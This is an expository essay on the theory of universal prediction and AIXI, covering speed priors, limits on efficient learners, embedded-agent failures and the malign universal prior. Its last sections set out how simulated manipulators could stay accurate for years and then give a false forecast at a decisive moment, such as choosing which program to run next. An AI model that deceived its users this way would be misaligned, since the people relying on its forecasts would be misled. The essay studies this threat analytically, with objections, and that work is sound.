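Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps. For the first million bits, its weight in the speed prior $S_{Kt}$ is $2^{-100}$ divided by $10^{12}$, or about $2^{-140}$. Each wrong guess halves the probability of the data, so a forecaster that uses $S_{Kt}$ makes at most 139 wrong guesses in those million bits. The universal mixture makes at most 100 over all time. The limit for $S_{Kt}$ grows only logarithmically with the number of bits, reaching 179 after a trillion.

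For random sources, Filan and colleagues prove that $S_{Kt}$ has an expected excess loss of at most $2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n D_n}$ over $n$ steps, where $L_n$ is the expected loss of a forecaster that knows the source and $D_n$ grows no faster than $\log n$. The bound holds for every source whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the string's length.

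They could not prove the same result for Schmidhuber's version and suspect that it is false. The difficulty is the doubled penalty on length. A string of $n$ fair coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than $n$ bits, so the proof guarantees it a weight of only about $2^{-2n}$, while its true probability is $2^{-n}$. This allows one extra bit of loss per toss, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

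| Predictor | Sources it provably learns | Cost of calculating its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Universal mixture | All computable sources | No program can calculate them |
| $S_{Kt}$ | All sources that can be estimated in polynomial time | At most doubly exponential, but not polynomial |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | Deterministic sequences that can be computed in polynomial time | At most exponential, but not polynomial |

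The lower limits on running time again come from Putnam's construction and need no unproven assumption. If a polynomial-time program could approximate $S_{Kt}$ closely, the sequence constructed to make its predictions fail would also be computable in polynomial time. $S_{Kt}$ would then have to learn that sequence, which is a contradiction. In general, a predictor that learns everything in a class of this kind cannot belong to the class. Vladimir Vovk obtained a polynomial-time predictor in 1989, but only by fixing a limit on the sources' running time in advance, so it has no guarantee for slightly slower sources.

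Computation time can be much lower on particular data. If a deterministic polynomial-time program generates the data, Schmidhuber's prior can be approximated along that sequence in polynomial time, because the right program appears in an early phase. For $S_{Kt}$, the corresponding upper bound is still exponential.

### Simple to one reasoner, random to another

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Suppose a generator has a 1,000-bit program and turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The universal mixture includes the generator with the correct seed as a hypothesis of about 1,256 bits, so its total log-loss on the output is at most about 1,256 bits. After slightly more than 256 bits of output, usually only one seed still fits, and an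 unlimited reasoner can predict the rest.

An efficient forecaster cannot find that seed by trying all $2^{256}$ possibilities. If the generator is secure, the forecaster can do no better than guess, and loses about a million bits.

The speed prior does not capture this difference. If the generator takes a billion steps, the time penalty adds only 30 bits to the 1,256, so $S_{Kt}$ also gives the output a high probability. The penalty covers only the time to run the correct program. The time to find that program is part of the time needed to calculate $S_{Kt}$.

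Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead limit the observer. For random data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they consider every program $P$ that can sample from a probability distribution and calculate its probabilities within the limit. They choose the one that minimizes

$$|P| \;+\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program and the second is its expected log-loss. When their sum is minimized, the first term is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can extract, and the second is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

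Here is an example with made-up numbers for a data set of 10,000 bits.

| Model | Program length | Expected log-loss | Total | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 | Yes |
| Approximate patterns | 500 | 8,000 | 8,500 | Yes |
| Exact rule | 300 | 0 | 300 | No |

An unlimited observer uses the exact rule, but the limited one does best with the approximate patterns, so the epiplexity is 500 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 8,000. The limited observer's model is longer than the rule that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules update a grid of cells. An observer with enough computing power can just run the rules, but one without it does better to learn about the shapes that emerge and how they move and collide.

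A world with a short description may still require a long model if the short description takes too long to use. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a poor guide to which model a limited reasoner should prefer. This weakens the argument for simplicity weighting from short data.

Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy close to its full length and nearly constant epiplexity. The theorem assumes that the generator is secure even against algorithms given extra information for each input length. Such generators exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, even for algorithms with that kind of extra information. Nobody has proved that these one-way functions exist, though modern cryptography relies on them.

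Under the same assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. That is very little structure, and they acknowledge that it is far less than they measure in natural data. In practice, they estimate epiplexity from how a neural network's loss falls during training. These estimates depend on the network and the training procedure, and they don't rule out that another efficient program would find more structure.

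### The best efficient model may be far from the truth

*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) asks what an efficient model should learn from pseudorandom data. Let $D$ be the distribution of the generator's outputs, $U$ the uniform distribution on strings of the same length $n$, and $\mu$ an efficient model. The model may store extra information, as a trained network does in its weights, and it must give every string at least some minimum probability. Fortnow proves that if $\mu$ fits $D$ at least as well as $U$ does, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, then $\mu$ is almost identical to $U$.

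The proof turns the model into a test of randomness. For each string $x$, calculate the score

$$f(x) \;=\; \log_2 \frac{2^{-n}}{\mu(x)}.$$

The score's average over truly random strings is the divergence of $U$ from $\mu$, which is never negative. Its average over the generator's outputs is at most zero, because $\mu$ fits them at least as well as $U$ does. If the averages differed noticeably, the score could be used to distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, and the generator would not be secure. Both averages must therefore be close to zero, so $\mu$ is close to $U$.

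With a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, the uniform distribution diverges from the true distribution by 999,744 bits (if different seeds give different outputs), and no efficient model does noticeably better. Fortnow considers it a strength of machine learning that a model can handle what it cannot compute by treating it as chance. That is the right response to this data, but the best model available to an efficient reasoner can still miss almost everything that a reasoner with unlimited computation would know.

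Even when a good efficient model exists, finding it may be infeasible. In an example from Fortnow, each item of data is an encrypted message followed by the original, and one secret key encrypts them all. A model with the key stored in it can decrypt each message and predict the original perfectly. A learner that could find this model from the data would have broken the encryption. An efficient learner therefore fails, even though realizability holds (the correct hypothesis is in the class) and the hypothesis is fast to use. Solomonoff's theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes unlimited computation, which is enough to test every possible key with Bayes' rule.

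Hirahara and Nanashima start from the opposite assumption, that time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is easy to compute on average. Under this assumption, they construct an algorithm that predicts data from any unknown randomized program with running time $t$, in time polynomial in $t$. This efficient counterpart of Solomonoff's theory would predict the output of any efficient pseudorandom generator, so if the assumption is true, no such generator is secure and most modern cryptography can be broken.

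## What fails when the agent is part of its world?

AIXI needs more computing power than any program among its hypotheses. This is not a problem under the separation premise, where AIXI is outside the world it predicts. But a real agent runs on hardware that the world can heat, damage or copy, and it may share that world with agents as capable as itself.

The premise has two parts. The first is that every hypothesis takes the agent's actions as inputs without explaining them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter repeat a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating the player. The second is that AIXI's hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, while its own choices are at best limit computable, so in general no hypothesis describes a world that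 contains AIXI.

### Two AIXIs in one world

Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies forever. In every round, each shows one side of a coin. The first gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. For simplicity, both agents care only about the next reward and break ties by a fixed rule.

Suppose each agent gives some positive weight, $w_1$ or $w_2$, to its true environment, which consists of the game and the other agent. In every round, one of the agent's two actions would earn a reward of 1, and the true hypothesis predicts which. By the earlier counting argument for one-step agents, the first agent loses fewer than $1/w_1$ rounds in total, and the second loses fewer than $1/w_2$. But one of them loses each round, so their combined losses grow without limit, which contradicts these bounds. At least one of the agents therefore has no hypothesis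 that describes its opponent.

This is a counterexample, not just a flaw in the proof, and neither a different universal machine nor more data would help. Realizability fails for at least one agent, and so does the guarantee that that agent makes only finitely many mistakes. Its forecasts still have bounded regret relative to each of its hypotheses, but those hypotheses may all predict the opponent badly.

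Game theorists call this difficulty the grain of truth problem, which goes back to Kalai and Lehrer's work on repeated games. The task is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates it with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

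One class of policies consists of those that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever an agent believes about which of these policies it faces, its best response is also in the class. This is no longer true if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. After a defection, it may be worth offering to cooperate again in case the other player is using tit for tat, but no policy in the class makes that offer first.

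### Would AIXI drop an anvil on itself?

In the best-known informal objection, AIXI runs on a computer in a laboratory and drops an anvil on that computer to see what happens. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue by Rob Bensinger, the critic grants that such an agent could predict the contents of its own memory chips, but says it would still assume that its future actions will come from undamaged memories. Bensinger adds that death is not a simple hypothesis for AIXI, because a program that reproduces all the percepts so far and then prints a new "death" symbol forever is longer than some program that reproduces the same percepts and continues as before.

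An engineer could lower the reward whenever the agent lifts the anvil. Bensinger objects that this teaches the agent to predict what the engineer thinks is dangerous, which may not include unfamiliar threats. The agent might also notice that punishments follow the movement of a hand towards a button and conclude that there would be no punishments without the hand.

The argument about simplicity seems weak to me when the damage is crude. The shortest program for a camera's images may well be one that simulates the laboratory, including the camera, and reads off the signal in the cable. When an anvil crushes the equipment in this simulation, the signal goes dead, and the program needs no special rule about death. An AIXI that had watched other machines break could learn this. It would then avoid the anvil if it expected less reward from a dead signal than from a live one. Wyeth reports that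 Hutter has always denied that AIXI would drop the anvil, on the grounds that people who believed in immaterial souls mostly managed to look after their bodies. (One reader of Wyeth's replied that people also feel pain.)

Subtler damage is harder to handle. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation can flip bits in its computer and change what it does. Suppose a clean room offers a reward of 0.8 per step. A contaminated room offers 1 for pressing the correct button and 0 for the wrong one, but radiation makes the robot press the wrong one 30 percent of the time.

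If AIXI's history records the buttons that the robot actually pressed, AIXI learns that the correct button always gives a reward of 1. This is true, and AIXI plans to press that button every time, so it values the contaminated room at 1. It keeps going back, even though it receives only 0.7 there. The theorem that AIXI learns the value of its own policy doesn't help, because the robot isn't following that policy.

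Wyeth and Hutter's remedy, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, recalculates at every step which actions AIXI would have chosen in the past and uses those as the inputs. The radiation then counts as part of the environment. The agent learns that choosing the correct button gives an average reward of 0.7, and it stays in the clean room. Wyeth proves that, for computable interference, this agent gets exactly the reward AIXI would get in a world whose rules included the interference. Wyeth also expects such an agent to avoid the anvil if engineers have first tampered with its computer in harmless ways, because it could infer that crushing the computer would permanently interfere with its actions.

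### When others can read the agent's code

Others can also learn about an agent by inspecting its hardware. Nate Soares describes a game in which a robot can trade cargo worth \$1 for cargo worth \$100. The other party agrees only if the first eight registers of the robot's memory contain a short program that visibly commits the robot to the trade. A simple hand-written program wins this game, but AIXI*tl*, the computable relative of AIXI, never does, however long it trains, because it controls only its output register and not the rest of its code.

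Wyeth replies that AIXI is incomputable, so it has no source code for anyone to read, and that such situations hardly ever occur. A person would also do badly in a negotiation that depended on the exact state of their neurons. Wyeth suggests that a practical agent could treat some of its own thoughts as actions, which would give it about as much control as a person has.

The first of these replies doesn't work for AIXI*tl*, which does have source code and is the agent Soares's game was built for. Hutter claims that AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within the same limits, given a proof of that program's value, but this claim is about what passes through the input and output channels. If rewards also depend on the program's text, a much smaller program can do better, so the claim needs the separation premise.

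In another of Soares's games, a box holds ten prizes and lets an agent take one. The agent could get all ten by reversing a hash, but that takes a lot of computation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects the agent heating up. Soares objects that AIXI has no concept of itself as hardware that gets hot. Wyeth finds the example weak, because an approximation of AIXI that can control which computations its hardware runs will learn the effects of running them. If it can't control them, Wyeth considers the game unfair, though the agent could still learn from experience to predict that it will heat up.

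Wyeth largely agrees with the critics about self-modification. AIXI assumes that it will remain AIXI, so it cannot represent the effects of a change to its own decision procedure. It also has no use for faster hardware, a calculator or a notepad, because it already computes everything instantly. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address the problems of agents with limited computation, and instead asks how an agent with unlimited computation should act when it is part of its world.

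### One distribution over actions and percepts

Paul Christiano raised a different worry, that AIXI might discover that the computer it runs on already explains its actions, conclude that its choices have no effect, and begin to act erratically. Wyeth disagrees because AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as input, so a physical explanation of those actions only makes a program longer.

But we can change the model so that the actions do need explaining. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this agent in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and call it joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's universal mixture to the whole sequence $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots$, in which actions and percepts alternate, and forecasts each percept by

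$$\xi_{\text{joint}}(e_t \mid \text{history}, a_t) \;=\; \frac{\xi(a_1 e_1 \dots a_t e_t)}{\xi(a_1 e_1 \dots a_t)}.$$

The agent then plans as AIXI does, but a hypothesis now gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well, so the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world.

Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this agent fails. It might fail because its choices are not lower semicomputable, so the complete sequence may not come from any hypothesis in the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask whether the agent still learns to predict the percepts in the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions.

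Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane studied this question for sequences of bits in 2011. They found a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it, yet the universal mixture's probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1. Wyeth and Hutter read the first bit of each pair as an action and the second as a reward. The environment then follows a very simple rule, that the reward equals the action, but for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never fully learns it.

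The probability that joint AIXI assigns to these rewards falls to zero over the whole history. If the copying rule takes 20 bits to describe, AIXI's mixture always assigns them a probability of at least about one in a million. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's mixture.

The failure comes from the semimeasure loss. Suppose that at some step the joint mixture gives the copied bit a probability of 0.6 and the other bit 0.001, leaving 0.399 unassigned. Solomonoff's normalization divides both probabilities by their total, 0.601, which raises the forecast for the copied bit to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized agent learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

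So the failure does occur for the unnormalized mixture under adversarial actions, but normalization removes it in deterministic worlds. Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would choose one of the harmful sequences itself. Both results concern forecasts, not how much reward the agent would collect.

Wyeth and Hutter mention a hybrid that includes all of joint AIXI's hypotheses but updates their weights only on how well they predict percepts. This mixture dominates AIXI's, so it keeps the usual guarantee for forecasts. The trouble with joint AIXI therefore comes from letting actions change the weights, not from including hypotheses that link actions to percepts.

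### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Another approach is to enlarge the class of hypotheses so that it contains the agent. This approach uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Does this program print 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The programs can consult the oracle themselves, which seems to lead to paradox.

A program can ask an oracle whether it will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always prints 0, and if it always answers no, the program always prints 1, so the oracle is wrong either way. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, here 1/2. To be consistent, it must answer yes to this program half the time,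 which makes the program print 1 half the time.

When a program never prints anything, the oracle also distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs, so every program defines proper probabilities, with no semimeasure loss.

Leike and colleagues use these oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable environments. The universal mixture over the class belongs to the class, and so does the best policy for that mixture. To choose between two actions with values $V_1$ and $V_2$, the agent takes a program that prints 1 with probability $(V_1 - V_2 + 1)/2$ and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. For values of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle must answer yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal,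 the oracle may answer at random, and either action is fine.

Ties are one reason ordinary AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses, and here the oracle breaks them. The oracle's random answers also block the argument about two AIXIs playing matching pennies, which assumed that each agent's opponent was deterministic. Leike and colleagues show that one of these oracles is limit computable, so in principle a program can approximate the whole construction.

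This repair replaces separation with the assumption that everyone uses the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. An oracle is consistent if it predicts "left" for both or "right" for both. The drivers pass safely if they consult the same oracle, but they may collide if they consult different ones. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people in general. They suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

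### What the agents learn about each other

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own policy. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor prove that in any computable repeated game where each player knows its own payoffs and sees the others' moves, Bayesian players with a shared oracle eventually play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium. The 2016 paper had stated that the players must also know that their opponents are Bayesian, but the later proof doesn't need this assumption.

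Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that such learning is impossible. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both sides of the coin have exactly the same expected value. If the payoffs change by tiny random amounts, exact ties practically never occur. The players then stop randomizing, which makes them predictable and lets their opponents exploit them. Wyeth and colleagues answer that arbitrary real-number changes lie outside their countable class. Within the class, the oracle can make the two values exactly equal through the way it completes the programs that never stop.

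When the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough for them to learn to play well. Leike and colleagues give two Bayesian agents dogmatic priors and let them play matching pennies. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's next side, but its prior makes it expect permanent punishment if it changes. Both agents accurately predict their own rewards, yet neither ever improves its play.

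Thompson sampling works here, as it did for single agents. If every player uses it, the probability that a given player's policy is within any chosen margin of the best response tends to 1. As before, a player can meet this standard despite having made irreversible mistakes earlier. Players can also still hold false beliefs about what would have happened after moves that nobody made, since they may never learn the answer.

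### When the agent can learn where it ends

A reflective oracle also fixes joint AIXI. The agent's actions become computable with the oracle, so the true sequence of actions and percepts is among the hypotheses, and the ordinary convergence theorems apply. Wyeth compares this agent's joint mixture with one that predicts actions and percepts separately, as the mixtures of Self-AIXI do. With the oracle, each mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. An agent that starts with separate mixtures can therefore learn that it is part of its world, and one that starts with a joint mixture can learn that it isn't.

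The agent benefits from this only if it plans just one step ahead and predicts what it will do afterwards. In the example of the contaminated room, it learns that it tends to press the wrong button there, so it stays out. But it can also distrust itself for no good reason, like the agent in the corridor that never set out because it expected to turn back. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its own future choices acts almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken. Wyeth's alternative to assuming separation is therefore to assume the shared oracle and some form of self-trust that nobody has yet stated correctly.

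### Playing against a copy

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues develop a theory of agents that are part of the world they predict. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and information about one can change its beliefs about the other.

This matters most when an agent meets a copy of itself. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

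An agent that separates itself from the world, and knows that both players choose at the same time, treats the other's choice as fixed. If it thinks the other cooperates with probability $c$, cooperating is worth $0.6c$ and defecting is worth $0.2 + 0.8c$. Defecting is better for every $c$, so two such agents defect and get 0.2 each. An agent that reasons this way follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes.

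An agent of the kind that Meulemans and colleagues describe uses evidential decision theory, so it judges cooperation by what it would expect if it learned that it had cooperated. If the other player is an exact copy, both players make the same choice, so cooperating is worth 0.6 and defecting 0.2. The agent may instead be unsure whether the other player is a copy, and think that a player who is not a copy cooperates half the time.

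| Chance that the other player is a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The agent cooperates if this chance is above 3/7, or about 43 percent.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours universes with similar agents, because a program can describe one policy and use it twice. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, though the amount may be small. Suppose the instruction to reuse the agent's policy takes 10 bits. Universes in which the other player is a copy then start with about a thousandth of the total weight of those in which it isn't. That is far below 43 percent, so the agent would defect at first.

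Evidence can change this. If the agent has seen the other player make the same choice as itself in ten earlier situations, where an unrelated player would have matched it half the time, the odds that the other player is a copy rise by a factor of 1,024, which brings the probability to about 1/2. The agent then cooperates, though it would still have defected after nine matches.

Ordinary AIXI might also cooperate here, though for a mistaken reason. It isn't given the information that the players move at the same time, and its hypotheses include a world in which the other player sees each action and copies it. If AIXI's earlier choices varied and the other player always matched them, this hypothesis would gain weight, and AIXI would cooperate to make the other player cooperate. Separation therefore rules out one argument for cooperation, but AIXI may still cooperate.

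Predicting its own actions doesn't guarantee that an agent will cooperate with its copy, either. Suppose an agent is nearly certain that both it and its copy will defect. It assigns a probability of 1 percent to cooperating by accident while the copy defects, and 0.1 percent to both cooperating on purpose. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would believe there was only about a 9 percent chance (0.1/1.1) that the copy had too. Cooperating is then worth about 0.05 and defecting about 0.2. The agent therefore defects, as it predicted, and never gets evidence that would change its mind.

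The convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues allows for such cases. It guarantees that the agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. The stronger embedded equilibrium also requires the beliefs about similarity to be true. The theorem assumes that the true universe, including the agent, is among the hypotheses, rather than that the agent is separate from its environment. The universal version relies on a reflective oracle to make this possible.

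## Can minds simulated inside the prior bias its predictions?

The universal mixture includes programs that simulate universes, and some of these may contain intelligent beings. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that such beings could take control of the mixture's predictions. A universal predictor might then be accurate for years but give a false forecast just when someone relied on it for an important decision. The argument applies to passive forecasters as well as to AIXI.

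### The argument step by step

1. The universal prior weights a program by its length and ignores its running time. A short program that simulates a universe for billions of years therefore gets a high weight.
2. Some universes with simple laws produce intelligent life.
3. The program also needs an output rule, which determines what part of the simulated universe it prints. Residents who understand their own physics can guess which output rules are simple and arrange matter in the places that those rules read.
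4. Some residents want to influence other universes, and they look for places where someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision.
5. They work out what data the predictor there will have seen, and make their universe's output match those data. The evidence then supports their program as strongly as it supports a correct description of the predictor's world.
6. At the moment of the decision, they output something else. If the question is which computer program to run next, for example, the false forecast could favour one that serves their goals.

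*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020), a restatement of the argument, uses an analogy to explain why the shortest program for our data might involve another universe. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's `exec` command runs text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any long program is to type `exec` with each character repeated ten times and put the ordinary program in quotation marks. Similarly, if our universe is awkward to describe on some universal machine, the shortest program for our data may describe a simpler universe whose residents simulate ours.

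### Comparing description lengths

Suppose the correct hypothesis about the predictor's world takes $h$ bits to write down. These bits specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and which data to predict, such as the signal from a particular camera.

The manipulators' hypothesis needs $m$ bits for their universe, an output rule they can control, and the chance that they try this. If one civilization in 1,000 tries, that chance accounts for about 10 of those bits. The manipulators also have to choose which data to imitate. If they chose among all possible data streams in proportion to the universal prior, the chance of choosing ours would be about $2^{-h}$, so their hypothesis would effectively take $m + h$ bits and always be less probable than the honest one.

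They can do better by ignoring data that nobody uses for an important decision. Suppose the important data streams have a fraction $f$ of the prior's total weight. Leaving out the rest makes each important stream $1/f$ times as likely to be chosen, which saves $g = \log_2(1/f)$ bits. The ratio of the two weights is then

$$\frac{\text{manipulators}}{\text{honest}} \;=\; \frac{2^{-(m+h-g)}}{2^{-h}} \;=\; 2^{\,g-m}.$$

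The manipulators' hypothesis outweighs the honest one if the saving $g$ is larger than the penalty $m$. The table uses made-up values of $h = 500$ and $m = 50$.

| Saving $g$ | Manipulators' total | Honest total | Manipulators' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 520 bits | 500 bits | 0.0001% |
| 50 bits | 500 bits | 500 bits | 50% |
| 60 bits | 490 bits | 500 bits | 99.9% |

Xu uses Conway's Game of Life to estimate how many bytes it takes to specify a suitable universe. The rules take about 6 bytes in the most compact programming language, a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid takes 8, and an output rule takes 2, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. But nobody has shown that any pattern of that size leads to intelligent life, and Xu's range extends to 1,000 bytes.

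To estimate the saving, Xu suggests that perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a universal machine that suits the manipulators, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together these factors save only 30 to 40 bits, far less than 128. Xu's case therefore depends on a further saving, which arises because most data streams in most universes are never fed to a predictor of this kind. Xu guesses that describing a situation in which one is takes at least a million bytes, but has reservations about this figure. The saving cannot exceed $h$, since no data stream can have a probability above one.

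### Which steps have a proof?

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every computable universe has positive weight in the prior, however long it runs | Proof |
| On some universal machine, a hypothesis that departs from the truth at a chosen step has 99.9% of the weight just before that step | Proof |
| The mixture's total log-loss exceeds the honest hypothesis's by at most $h$ bits | Proof |
| Some simple universe has residents who would try to influence the prior | No proof |
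| They could identify the predictor and output the right data | No proof |
| On an ordinary universal machine, $g$ is larger than $m$ | No proof |

The second claim follows from the method behind the dogmatic prior. We give nearly all the weight to a program that prints the history so far and then a false symbol, and the rest to an ordinary universal mixture. The machine that assigns these weights is contrived, and the program contains no minds. Christiano's argument is more worrying because it is supposed to apply to machines that nobody designed to fail.

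### Can the residents control the output?

Michael Cohen objected that the residents cannot learn the output rule. In a standard model of computation, a program writes its output on a tape that it never reads, so nothing on that tape affects the simulated universe. For every rule that prints 1 in some situation, an equally simple rule prints 0 in the same situation, so residents who build a beacon cannot know what it will transmit.

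Christiano replied that they do not need to know. Suppose they encode the data by flashing red for 1 and blue for 0. A rule that reverses the colours prints the wrong history, so Bayes' rule eliminates it. The rule that prints the correct history also prints the false symbol at the end as they intended. This answers the objection about symmetry, but the beacon still has to be something a simple rule would read. If only one suitable rule in a million reads it, that adds 20 bits to $m$.

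Timing causes a similar problem, because the simplest output rules start printing at the beginning of the universe, long before it contains life. Xu replies that a program can specify an enormous starting time in a few bits. The honest hypothesis also has to specify when its data begin.

Cohen's other objection is that a program could select the important data streams directly, without simulating any residents. It would make the same saving $g$ and never give a false forecast on purpose. Cohen's rough estimates were 30 bits for this direct program and 96 for the manipulators, made up as follows:

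- 18 bits for a universe in which intelligent life emerges.
- 18 bits for output that has not begun too early.
- 40 bits for successful control of the output (Cohen later lowered this to 25).
- 20 bits for residents who decide to imitate important data and later depart from them.

On the original figures, the direct program outweighs the manipulators by a factor of $2^{66}$. Christiano expects the opposite, because defining an important decision and the universal prior may take more bits than describing a simple universe in which life evolves. Both positions rest on intuition about the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

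### Can they identify the predictor?

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the residents could work out whom to target. *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024) points out that the universal prior is incomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can use it or simulate someone who does. The residents could influence this prior, but they could only study people who use an approximation. A practical approximation would favour fast programs, and simulating a universe to predict a camera is extremely slow, so it would give the residents almost no weight.

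Also, a simulation that has to include the residents' own universe always lags behind the original, so the residents would learn which of their actions affected a forecast only after they had taken that action.

One commenter replied that influence does not require a complete simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will judge the advice without building a copy of the government.

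That reply is more convincing about how the manipulators would choose a target than about how they would imitate its data. A million camera images contain details that they could not work out by general reasoning, and every wrong bit lowers the weight of their hypothesis. They would probably have to simulate the predictor's world up to the decision. They could do this if the world were computable until then, for instance because nobody had used the universal prior before. If earlier forecasts had affected the data, they would need another way to work out the result.

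Xu describes a possible defence in which precise historical details determine which universal machine the predictor uses. Manipulators who could not predict the choice would have to divide their effort among many machines, which would reduce their saving $g$.

Simulated civilizations may have conflicting goals, but their influences won't necessarily cancel out. The prior's weights fall exponentially with program length, so one civilization may dominate. Xu adds that if 100 civilizations were equally influential, each could act with a probability of 1 percent, which would give each an equal share of the influence on average.

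### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth rejected Christiano's argument in the earlier responses to critics of AIXI, because assuming that our world is a simulation seemed to make the hypothesis longer without explaining anything more, and each day without an intervention would count against it. Wei Dai's reply led to an exchange about description lengths, which Wyeth takes up in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria.

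Dai supposes that the two universes have the same laws but different starting conditions. The two descriptions then have these lengths:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{honest:}\quad & K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{Predictoria's start} \mid \text{laws}) + \text{pointer to the planet}\\
\text{simulated:}\quad & K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{Adversaria's start} \mid \text{laws}) + \text{pointer to the simulation}
\end{aligned}$$

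Here $K(A \mid B)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $A$ when $B$ is known. Adversaria's computers and its plans for intervention need no separate description, because they develop from its starting conditions. Dai concludes that the two lengths may be nearly equal, and that Adversaria gains an advantage by running a trillion simulations.

Running more copies of a simulation adds little to their combined weight in the prior. Specifying one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits, which reduces the weight of each by a factor of a trillion. Together, the copies then have about the same weight as a single simulation that doesn't need those bits. Wyeth likewise denies that a trillion copies multiply the weight by a trillion.

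Wyeth's view changed because of the pointer to the data. The universal prior isn't restricted to data from a predictor's sensors. The data could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest hypothesis needs bits to specify a robot's camera. Adversaria simulates only places where someone makes decisions, so its description includes much of this information without extra bits. Wyeth had previously assumed that Adversaria would need the whole pointer too.

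Wyeth now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. For the argument to work, Adversaria has to be simple, develop intelligent life fairly quickly and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other universes. If there are several such universes, their inhabitants may also need to coordinate without being able to communicate.

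### A few errors can be enough

The strongest general defence of the universal prior is the limit on its total error. In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth argues that manipulators cannot keep any influence in the long run, because every false forecast lowers the weight of their hypothesis. Wentworth concludes that enough data before the first real use would remove the problem.

But data from before the decision do not help if both hypotheses predict them equally well. In the last row of the table, the odds in favour of the manipulators are 1,024 to 1, and they would stay the same if both hypotheses correctly predicted a million more symbols.

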